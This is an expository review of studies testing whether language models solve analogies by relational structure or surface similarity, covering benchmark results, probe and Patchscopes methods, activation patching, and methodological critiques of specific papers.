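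In a separate check on a simple matrix, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions. It may have struggled because a blank at the end makes the answer the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to predict. In any case, an irrelevant feature had a large effect on its accuracy. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly mattered, so GPT-4 wasn't relying heavily on familiar digits either. (The symbol version left out problems in which the numbers rise or fall, since symbols have no natural order.)

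### Comparing models with people on new problems

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) designed problems that link words to strings of symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to find the string for "oval". A square is a special rectangle and a circle is a special oval, so the answer is c c. They gave these problems to students at Brown University and to several models, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama-405B.

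On the basic version, none of these three models did significantly worse than the students. Older or smaller models did much worse. GPT-3 gave the expected answer about half the time, and Pythia-12B, a small open model, never did.

When Musker and colleagues shuffled the rows of the problems, the students did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow" with its own string, lowered the performance of students and models about equally.

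They then tested how much the words mattered. With the words removed, students and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%, because the pattern in the symbols was enough. They then put unrelated words, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", beside the same symbols. Compared with the basic version, scores fell by about 15 percentage points for students, 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4. Both models could complete the pattern in the symbols, but irrelevant words often stopped them. Only eight students took this version, so the size of the gap between students and models is uncertain.

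People also make mistakes when the words are misleading. When only the last word was unrelated to the others, the students scored roughly 50 points lower than they had with no words. That may be a reasonable mistake, since the earlier words fit together and gave the students some reason to expect that the last one would too.

Since solvers could complete the basic version from the symbols alone, a good score on it doesn't show that they used the relation between the words. Musker and colleagues therefore wrote a version that blocks this shortcut:

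- pants: H # H
- glove: X # X
- torso: V
- foot: Z
- head: M
- shirt: V # V
- hat: ?

A shirt covers the torso, and its string is the torso's letter on both sides of a #. A hat covers the head, whose letter is M, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have several reasonable answers and would be right about a quarter of the time. Students and Claude 3 scored about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B scored about 35%. GPT-4 had matched Claude 3 on the basic version, which would not have revealed this difference on its own.

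In another experiment, the solver had to work out which features mattered. "Horse" and "cat" were each paired with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two. The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and the type of symbol depends on whether the animal is a mammal, so "human" should get two asterisks. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students on any of the four versions of this task. GPT-4 did well when the features were categories but badly when it had to match a number. Musker and colleagues attribute this to trouble with numbers rather than with analogy, as Webb and colleagues had done for the altered alphabets. Musker and colleagues don't think this explains the models' sensitivity to row order and random words.

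### Stories with a tempting wrong answer

Webb and colleagues took their story problems from earlier research by Gentner and others. In one source story, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the right answer, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. Both answers are about Cindy and records, so neither shares more nouns with the mule's story.

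Lewis and Mitchell noticed another surface similarity. The right answer often matched the source story sentence by sentence, while the wrong one usually didn't. When they rewrote the right answers to remove this match, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both GPT-4 and people therefore probably relied on sentence structure for some of their original successes. With only 18 stories, it isn't clear that GPT-4 relied on it more than people did.

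The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy. It chose correctly on all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but on only 13 when the right answer came second. People scored 78% in both orders.

In these problems surface similarity either favoured neither answer or pointed to the right one. Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *STORYANALOGY*, made it point to a wrong one. They collected about 24,000 pairs of short stories, and people rated each pair from 0 to 3 for how similar its topics were and, separately, for how similar its relations were. The multiple-choice questions use pairs with low topic similarity and high relation similarity. Each question adds two wrong answers chosen at random and one chosen because its nouns resemble those of the source. Here is one question, slightly shortened:

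| | Story |
|---|---|
| Source | Acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock. |
| Right answer | Salty ocean water erodes metal. Corals thrive on metal. |
| Similar nouns | Growing roots break up rock. Plant acids dissolve it. |
| Random | Plants and animals reproduce. The population gets larger. |
| Random | A household puts out its recycling. A company collects it. |

People answered 85.7% of these questions correctly. The models' choices show where they went wrong:

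| | Similar nouns | Right answer | Either random story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMa-65B | 59.7% | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| ChatGPT | 59.5% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 37.1% | 7.1% |
| FlanT5-xxl | 37.2% | 45.4% | 17.4% |

Three of the four models chose the story with similar nouns more often than the correct one. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen the random stories far more often. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize surface similarity over structural similarity.

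There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the tempting answer in the example shares a relation with the source as well as nouns, since an acid breaks down rock in both. A model that chose it might have matched that relation and missed how the two sentences fit together. Second, GPT-3.5 averaged about 34% when asked only for the best analogy, but 44% when the question explained what an analogy is. Some of its wrong answers may have come from treating "best analogy" as "most similar story".

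Lee and colleagues later reused 360 of these questions with only two options, the right answer and the one with similar nouns. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Gemma-2-9B got 219 right, Qwen2.5-14B got 197 and Llama-2-13B got 150. Random guessing would get about 90. A model that always chose the first option would get zero, as would one that always chose the story with similar nouns, so we can't tell from the totals how many failures came from surface similarity and how many from the order of the options.

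*ARN* (2023), short for "Analogical Reasoning on Narratives", varies the surface similarity of the right and wrong answers separately. This gives four combinations:

| | Wrong answer looks like the source | Wrong answer looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer looks like the source | Surface similarity is little help | Surface similarity favours the right answer |
| Right answer looks different | Surface similarity favours the wrong answer | Surface similarity is little help |

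A model that followed only surface similarity would do well in the top right and badly in the bottom left. A model that followed only relations would do equally well in all four, if the stories were otherwise equally difficult. Comparing the four scores is more informative than averaging them, because the two effects could cancel out in an average.

In *ANALOBENCH*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied story length instead. They wrote 340 one-sentence stories and grouped them by shared meaning, so that "You can't pour from an empty cup" belongs with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 then expanded each story into two longer versions, of about 10 and about 30 sentences. Solvers had to choose the analogous story from four options.

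| | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Tulu2 (70B) | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |

With 30-sentence stories, Claude scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 wrote the longer stories, but it did about as well on versions written by Claude. The human scores come from small samples, with only 30 questions for the longest stories, and from three people who discussed their disagreements before settling on an answer.

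Cheng and colleagues chose wrong answers for their resemblance to the source, but Ye and colleagues took theirs from other groups of stories. A mistake on the latter test therefore doesn't show that surface similarity misled the model. The fall in scores shows that models had trouble finding a shared relation among many added details. The cause might be the irrelevant features or simply the extra text to keep track of.

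All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind those of late 2026. Their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do, but the ways of separating relations from surface similarity don't depend on the model.

### Distance between source and target

Two stories about shopping are closer in meaning than a story about a mule and one about a shopper. Webb and colleagues found that this kind of distance affected both people and GPT-3. On one set of four-term analogies, both did worse when the first pair of words was far in meaning from the second. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about three times as high on near problems as on far ones. A solver that uses only the shared relation should do equally well on both.

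On the story problems, GPT-3 did significantly better than chance when the source and candidate stories had similar characters and objects, but not when they had different ones (p = 0.065). People did better than chance in both cases. This doesn't establish that the task was harder for GPT-3 when the characters and objects differed, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and was nearly perfect when the characters and objects were similar. Lewis and Mitchell also cite a benchmark of over 1,000 story problems on which people beat every model tested, by a particularly large margin when source and target were far apart.

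A distance effect doesn't mean that a solver chooses answers by surface similarity. In the near stories, both the right and the wrong candidate resembled the source, so the solver couldn't have used resemblance to pick the right one. Surface similarity may instead have helped the solver find the relation, as it often helps people, by making it easier to see which character corresponds to which.

### Excluding problems that don't need the source

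Lee and colleagues wanted to keep only four-term problems for which a model knew both facts and needed the first pair to answer. They first removed by hand relations with several possible answers, such as "interested in", and relations that change over time, such as "head of state". This left about 50,000 problems, which they then filtered separately for each model.

Llama-2-13B solved 47% of the 1,733 problems in its filtered set, Gemma-7B solved 43% of 1,753, and Qwen2.5-14B solved 57% of 2,600. The filters remove problems that the model can solve without the first pair, so these percentages don't estimate how well the models handle analogies in general. Each model also had a different set of problems, so the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the three.

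Because the model can recall both facts when asked directly, a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a failure to find or apply the relation, though the model may still fail to recall a fact when it is one step in a longer problem. A right answer shows that the first pair made a difference, but not necessarily through the relation "author of", since "Jane Austen" may only have signalled that the answer should be a person.

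One could test this by replacing the first pair with one that also ends in a person but has a different relation, such as "Waterloo is to Napoleon as 1984 is to". If the model still produced "George Orwell", the original pair might have indicated only that the answer should be a person. If the answer changed, that would be better evidence that authorship mattered, although the new pair might have disrupted the output for another reason.

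### Examples that a model recalls for itself

In all these tests the researchers supply the source, but outside the laboratory a reasoner often has to find one. Webb and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with a well-known problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found it when the prompt included a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the prompt also included two unrelated stories, GPT-3 missed the solution, but it succeeded when instructed to consider the earlier stories. People often show the same pattern. This informal trial used very few problems, so it illustrates the difficulty of picking out a relevant source but doesn't measure it.

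*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) proposes analogical prompting, in which the model generates its own source examples for the analogy. The prompt contains a problem and instructions to "recall three relevant and distinct problems", explain their solutions and then solve the original. The method is inspired by the way people draw on relevant experience when they face something new.

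*Relevant or Random* (2024) tests whether model-written examples help because they are relevant. It compares them with model-written examples on unrelated subjects across a range of reasoning tasks. The unrelated examples did about as well and sometimes better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, random examples from biology improved performance by 4%. Performance depended most on whether the examples were correct.

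So an improvement from analogical prompting is not evidence that a model has carried a solution over from a relevant case. A correct biology example might help with a mathematics problem by showing how to set out an answer in steps. The example may therefore share a relevant feature with the problem even though its subject is irrelevant. The result also doesn't show whether models can use relevant examples when they need them, because a model that already knows how to solve school mathematics problems has little to gain from seeing another one. A harder test would use problems whose solution depends on a method that appears only in the relevant example.

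### Different rules with the same answers

In one of Webb and colleagues' altered-alphabet problems, two rules fit the same example. In the alphabet above, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The solver must then transform h r q a j. Sorting gives j r q a h, while swapping gives h a q r j, so the answer shows which rule the solver followed. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 fitted an alternative rule of this kind, a rate similar to that in people's errors.

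If the problem had asked about j a q r h instead, both rules would have given j r q a h. On a test of only such problems, however long, a model that swapped letters would get the same perfect score as one that sorted them.

Testers can add problems that separate these two rules, as Musker and colleagues did when they blocked the shortcut through the symbols. But they can only separate rules they have thought of, and for any finite set of problems, some different rules will give the same answers to all of them. A model could also have learned two rules and use whichever the prompt favours. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. *CAT, RAT, MEOW* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) found that small models' internal representations matched people's judgements of word similarity better than the models' written judgements did.

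Gemma-2-9B gave 219 correct answers out of 360, but this total doesn't show why it got the others wrong. The model could follow relations but often make mistakes, or it could follow relations in stories about some subjects and shared nouns in stories about others.

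## Reading relations from a model's hidden states

To find out why models get analogies wrong, Lee and colleagues looked for the relation in the model's hidden states. If "author of" can be read from them when the model answers correctly, but not when it answers incorrectly, then the errors probably involve the relation. They trained a probe and also used Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe one of its own hidden states in words. Either method can produce a result that looks like a relation but comes from something simpler.

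### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish prompts that contain the relation "author of" from prompts that don't. A linear probe, the most common kind, takes five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts of both kinds and save the hidden state of one token, such as the last, at one layer.
2. Label each saved state 1 if its prompt contained the relation and 0 if it didn't.
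3. Set some of the examples aside.
4. On the remaining examples, find weights w and a constant b that make p = sigmoid(w · h + b) close to 1 for states labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. Here h is the hidden state, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Count how often the probe gives the right label for the examples set aside.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. That makes p about 0.82, so the probe's label is 1. A real probe has thousands of weights. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer to see where the information becomes readable.

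Test examples must differ from the training examples in every relevant way. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on hidden states from step-by-step solutions that models had written. States from the same solution resemble each other, so the researchers put all the states from each question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could have succeeded by recognising a solution from the training set.

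A probe can also learn a task by itself, with little help from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to sort words into 45 grammatical categories. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random category, which it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its category.

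| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real categories and its accuracy on random labels. The small network did 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real categories, but it learned the random labels almost as well, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may do better on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

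High selectivity is weaker evidence for analogies than a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests. The survey treats it as a sign that the hidden states encode the property being probed. But random labels destroy every real pattern at once, so the control task measures only how well the probe memorises. Suppose the hidden states contain both a relation and the number of nouns that two stories share, and the two are correlated in the data. A probe that read only the number of shared nouns would have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

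To catch such a probe, we need to compare it with a simple baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut. If counting shared nouns works as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the hidden states contain the relation.

### Having a model describe its own hidden state

A probe can only choose between labels that someone has picked in advance. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model's ability to write instead:

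1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the hidden state of the token of interest.
2. Convert the saved state if necessary, for example when a different model will describe it.
3. Start running the describing model on a second prompt, which encourages a description and contains a placeholder such as "x".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and let the model continue writing.

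In one example, the method described the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. It first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. This suggests that the early layers had not yet combined the three words into one name. The method needs no training examples, yet it beat probes on six of twelve tests of factual and common-sense knowledge and did about as well on five of the others.

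Ghandeharioun and colleagues also point out its main weakness, which is that the model keeps computing after step 4 and can add information that the saved state didn't contain. The added information can come from the second prompt or the model's general knowledge, but not from the original prompt.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes on facts such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with the text and 38% with Patchscopes, and Ministral 8B averaged 68% and 27%. A describing model can therefore score well on such questions without any information from inside the inspected model.

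In another experiment, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and taught these facts only to the describing model. The inspected model had never encountered them, so a faithful description could not have included them. Patchscopes still produced the invented facts in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these matches were due to chance, since each type had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had several attempts at each question. But a second method, with only one attempt, also reached 45% on favourite foods, which shows that the describing model had supplied its own knowledge.

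### The relation in right and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues applied Patchscopes to their four-term problems, such as the one about *Persuasion* and *1984*. For each model, they took 500 problems it had solved and 500 it had not, and looked for two kinds of information.

The first was attributes, here meaning facts about the person or work itself. The description prompt listed names with short explanations, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ended with the placeholder. Lee and colleagues collected 100 Wikipedia passages about each person or work and listed the names in them. A description counted as correct if it contained at least one of these names.

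The second was the relation. For the state at "Jane Austen", the prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x". For the state at "1984", the prompt ended with "x is to George Orwell". A description counted as correct if it contained the right relation, in this case "author of".

Attributes were readable at "Jane Austen" and "1984" up to the middle-to-upper layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation was readable much less often when the answer was wrong. When the answer was right, the relation remained readable at "1984" into the upper layers, after the attributes had faded. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures reflect missing relational information, since the model still has the facts about each item.

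The contrast between right and wrong answers is evidence, because the description prompts had the same form in both cases. But it is hard to tell where the relation came from, because a prompt like "Persuasion is to x" already contains the title. If the saved state encodes only that x is Jane Austen, the model can work out "author of" while it writes the description. It knew both authors, since it could name them when asked directly. The prompt for "1984" even contains George Orwell, the answer the model was supposed to find.

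The same difficulty could produce the contrast between right and wrong answers. The model has to link *Persuasion* with Jane Austen both to describe the relation and to solve the analogy. If it links some pairs only weakly, it will tend to fail at both tasks, even if its hidden states never contained the relation itself. The solved and unsolved problems may also have had different mixtures of relations, some of which are easier to put into words.

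One control would be to take the state at "Jane Austen" from a sentence that doesn't mention *Persuasion*, such as "My sister is reading Jane Austen", and put it into the same description prompt. If "author of" came up just as often, the description would show only that the state identifies Austen. If it came up less often, the original state must have contained something about her link to the novel. Lee and colleagues don't report this comparison.

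The attribute measure is also more lenient than the relation measure. It needs only one matching name from a long list, while the relation has to be the right one. This leniency can hide differences, so the attributes in wrong cases may have been less intact than they appear.

### A probe for analogous stories

For stories, Lee and colleagues made two pairs from each of Cheng and colleagues' 360 questions. One pair matched the source story with the right answer, and the other matched it with the wrong story that had similar nouns. They then used a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of pair based on each attention head's output at the last token. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's accuracy was above the 50% expected by chance in the early layers and averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. Lee and colleagues infer that the model develops a representation of analogical structure that is separable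 from similarity in wording.

The way Cheng and colleagues chose the stories leaves word overlap as another possible explanation. They picked incorrect stories with nouns similar to the source's, but allowed correct ones only if people had rated their topics below 1 out of 3 for similarity to the source. They excluded incorrect stories that shared half or more of their words with the source, but the rest could still share many. In the question about acid and rock, the incorrect story repeats "acid", "plant" and "rock", while the correct one repeats none of the source's nouns.

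Noun similarity therefore predicts the label. A probe can use this as easily as it can use relations, because training can give similarity a negative weight, so that similar nouns count as evidence against an analogy. This might also help explain why the probe did so well when Qwen2.5-14B itself answered only 197 of the 360 questions correctly, although the two scores aren't directly comparable.

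Lee and colleagues don't report a baseline based on overlap, so their results don't rule this explanation out. They don't report a control task either, but one wouldn't have ruled it out. The rise in accuracy over the layers doesn't rule it out either, because the last token's state contains nothing about either story at first, and information about shared nouns has to reach it through the layers just as information about relations does.

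Cheng and colleagues' collection contains the material for a better test, because it includes every combination of similar and different topics and relations. These examples are slightly shortened:

| | Similar relations | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar topics | Fill a tray with cool water and put it in the freezer. / Fill a bucket with warm water and put it in the refrigerator. | A plant's remains become part of the soil. / Water evaporates into the air. |
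| Different topics | Fertilize the soil and mix in seeds. / Apply lotion to the skin and massage it in. | Gas condenses and gives off heat. / Someone expresses an emotion and feels calmer. |

The probe's training pairs came almost entirely from the bottom left and the top right. If it learned to recognise similar relations, it should classify the tray and the bucket as analogies, but if it learned to recognise dissimilar nouns, it should reject them and accept the gas and the emotion instead.

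In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a different question. Their probes predicted what a user's request would require, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or changing something in the outside world. They trained simpler classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, using only word counts, fragments of words or a general-purpose summary of each sentence's meaning. They then tested the probes and classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check an inventory, but the request already includes the number the user wants. Across four models, the probes beat the best simple classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. Because the test requests were written to make word choice misleading, word choice alone can't explain a lead that large.

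### Matching two stories token by token

Lee and colleagues also compared stories without training a classifier. Their mutual alignment score measures how well the tokens of two stories pair up at a given layer:

1. Take the hidden state of every token in the source story and in the candidate story.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every source token with every candidate token. This is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
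3. For each source token, find the most similar candidate token.
4. For that candidate token, find the most similar source token. If this leads back to the token from step 3, count one mutual match.
5. Divide the number of mutual matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

Suppose the source story contained only the tokens "acid", "dissolves" and "rock", and the candidate only "water", "erodes" and "metal", with these invented similarities:

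| | water | erodes | metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| acid | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| dissolves | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| rock | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Dissolves" is most similar to "erodes", and "erodes" is most similar to "dissolves", so they match. "Acid" is most similar to "water", but "water" is more similar to "rock", so "acid" has no match. "Rock" and "water" do match. The score is 2/3.

One of these matches is wrong, because the rock corresponds to the metal. If the similarity between "rock" and "metal" were 0.75 instead of 0.6, those two would match each other. "Acid" would still have no match, so the score would still be 2/3. A high score shows that tokens pair off, but someone has to look at the pairs to see whether they are correct. Lee and colleagues show one example of correct pairs, in which "water" matches "air" and "house" matches "lungs".

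They scored the source with the right story and with the wrong one, then subtracted the second score from the first. When the model answered correctly, the right story consistently scored higher, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the wrong story scored higher in most layers, and the right one scored only slightly higher in the middle layers.

Noun overlap is less of a problem here than for the probe. The same noun in two stories tends to have similar hidden states, and so to produce mutual matches. These matches raise the score of the *wrong* story, so the right story has to score higher despite the overlap. Overlap also can't acquire a negative weight, because this method involves no training.

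Other surface similarities could favour the right story. A language model wrote many of these stories as analogies to a given source, and they often copy the source's sentence pattern, as the soil and lotion stories do. Words such as "the" and "into" could then match each other and raise the score regardless of the relation. Recomputing the score without such words would help check this. The difference between right and wrong answers may also come partly from the questions. If the model tends to fail when the wrong story has unusually high overlap, the wrong story will score higher in those cases whether or not the alignment affected the model's choice.

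### Parallel stories and parallel phrases

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with prompting (simply asking the model) on two tasks. Both tasks involve ranking a set of candidates by how parallel they are to a given text.

The first task uses 872 short stories from *ARN*, each of which illustrates a proverb. Two stories count as parallel if they illustrate the same proverb. In one story, a new chief executive rushes into a bid for a small company and later discovers that the bid was a costly mistake. Its parallel is about someone who burned the turkey last year by using too much oil. Both illustrate that hindsight is twenty-twenty. A misleading candidate is also about a new chief executive, but this one realises in time that a new microchip won't work in the old laptop.

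The second task uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert marked phrases that echo each other. One set reads, in English, "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened, health might be wounded, life might die". The wrong candidates are other phrases from the same sermon.

The probe received the average hidden state of each text, along with the differences and products of the two averages, and learned to score parallel candidates above the rest. McGovern and colleagues evaluated the rankings by mean average precision. If the right candidates are in first and fourth place, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

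| Method | Stories | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of hidden states, Llama 1B | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Best probe, Llama 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance in the text alone | – | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small Llama models encode parallel phrases strongly but can't use that encoding when prompted, and that they encode parallel stories only weakly. The table's last row is a serious problem for the first conclusion. Parallel phrases are usually close together, so a classifier given only the number of tokens between two phrases did better than any probe. Adding the hidden states to the distance raised the score from 0.9843 to 0.9845. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that distance dominates this task.

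The baseline shows that the probe could have reached 0.93 without detecting any parallel in grammar or meaning, though it doesn't prove that the probe relied on distance. The probe's hidden states came from a run through the whole sermon, so neighbouring phrases shared most of their context. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which removed the information about distance. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore be partly due to this information being available to the probe but missing from the prompts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 0.9 without it, so the wording is enough for a capable model, but this doesn't show that a model with a billion parameters represents the same thing.

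The prompted Llama models also score at chance level. Each prompt had 20 candidates. If one is right and the order is random, the expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20)/20, or about 0.18. On both tasks, the models ranked the right candidate above a wrong one only 45% to 49% of the time. They had to score all 20 candidates, explain their top three and follow a fixed output format, so they may have failed at the format rather than at recognising parallels.

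This also affects the result for stories, where the probe and the prompted Llama models both score 0.35. If five of 20 candidate stories were right, random order would also score about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues give the number of right and wrong stories only as "X" and "Y", so we can't tell how far above chance the probe was, if at all. The matching scores may mean only that neither method found anything. The probe may also have missed a relation that the hidden states do contain, since averaging over a whole story can blur who did what to whom.

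Still, the story task has an advantage over the test of Lee and colleagues' probe, because *ARN* has lookalikes among both the parallel and the non-parallel stories. McGovern and colleagues also compared the texts using eight simple measures of shared words, grammar and meaning, and the results were similar for parallel and non-parallel stories. Overlap was therefore of little use to the probe in the story task, which reached 0.35. Lee and colleagues' probe, which could have used overlap, was right 82.9% of the time. The models, stories and performance measures all differ, so the comparison can't show what Lee and colleagues' probe had learned, but it is a good reason to test that probe on the tray and the bucket.

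A similar remedy for the sermons would be to choose wrong phrases that are as close to the original as the right ones. Choosing by distance alone would then do no better than guessing, so any better result would have to come from something else in the hidden states.

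## Interventions that test which relation a model uses

Even if a probe passed that test, it would show only that the hidden states contain information about grammar or meaning, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's computation partway through and see how the answer changes. They either replace part of the model's internal state or block information from passing from one token to another. The conclusions they can draw about relations depend on what else the change affects.

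### Activation patching and attention blocking

Activation patching compares a clean prompt, which the model handles well, with a corrupted prompt, an altered version that lacks something the model needs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use it to find attention heads that carry relations such as "opposite of":

1. Run the model on clean prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and save each attention head's output at the last token.
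2. Run it on a corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where the examples no longer share a relation. Record the probability of "dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average output on the clean prompts.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new one.

In symbols, if y is the right answer, then

effect of a head = P(y | corrupted prompt, head's output replaced) − P(y | corrupted prompt).

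If replacing a head's output raised the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.30, the head's effect would be 0.25. The head's overall score is its average effect over many prompts.

A head that carries only what the two prompts share, such as the arrows, will have no effect, because its output is the same in both. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore largely determines what the experiment tests, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out. For example, the original prompt might be "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". If the corrupted prompt begins with "France is to Paris", it lacks both the relation "author of" and the hint that the answer is a person, so a head that carries either could help restore "George Orwell". If it begins with "Waterloo is to Napoleon", it still hints that the answer is a person, so restoring the answer is better evidence that the head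 carries "author of".

The choice of output to measure also matters. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes removing the features most closely associated with a relation from hidden states, or adding them to neutral examples, and then measuring which relation a probe chooses. This shows which features the probe depends on, but the language model might give the same answer with or without them.

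Attention blocking tests where information comes from. Researchers block a token by forcing its attention weight to 0, which makes the other weights grow. In the earlier example, where "Austen" had a weight of 0.7, blocking it would raise "1984" from 0.2 to about 0.67 and everything else from 0.1 to about 0.33. If the answer changes, it probably depended on information that the last token got directly from "Austen". The test doesn't show what that information was, and the extra weight on the other tokens may also have contributed to the change.

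### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues blocked the last token's access to one part of the prompt at a time, each time across about a fifth of the model's layers. Information from "Jane Austen" mattered in slightly earlier layers than information from "1984". When the model had answered wrongly, blocking the word "as" also had a strong effect, especially in the early to middle layers. For these problems, they counted any change in the output, whether or not it was an improvement. So "as" influenced the wrong answers, but it could have either carried incorrect information about the first pair or failed to pass on correct information.

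They then tried to repair wrong answers in two steps. For problems with the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of", they replaced the first pair with one from a problem the model had solved. For example, "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle" might replace "Persuasion is to Jane Austen". If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state at the second name, here "Arthur Conan Doyle", into the word "as".

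| Share of errors repaired | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a better first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching "as", out of the errors that remained | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By both steps together | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that some errors come from failing to extract the relation and others from failing to apply it. They note that people mostly struggle with extraction and apply a relation fairly easily once they have it.

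The better first pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because any new pair gives the model a second attempt. We would need to know how many errors the model would have corrected when given a pair from another *failed* problem. For "official language of", a randomly chosen pair will also sometimes contain the answer, since French is an official language of many countries. Unless Lee and colleagues excluded such pairs, the model could have been right just by repeating the language.

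The patching result is probably exaggerated because it is the best result from trying every layer of the name with every layer of "as". Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which makes 1,600 combinations. Suppose that 100 errors remained and that every combination had a true repair rate of 20%. If the results were independent, the best combination would repair about 33% by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller. Luck is also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because patching into the early layers of "as" worked best in all three models. Choosing the layers on half of the problems and testing them on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

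A bigger problem for the claim about relations is that Lee and colleagues report no comparison with another patch, such as Doyle's state from a sentence that doesn't mention the book. The state at "Arthur Conan Doyle" contains facts about Doyle, including that he is a person, as well as any relation to the book. Copying all of it into "as" might help because it signals that the answer should be a person, or just because it disrupts a computation that would have produced a wrong answer.

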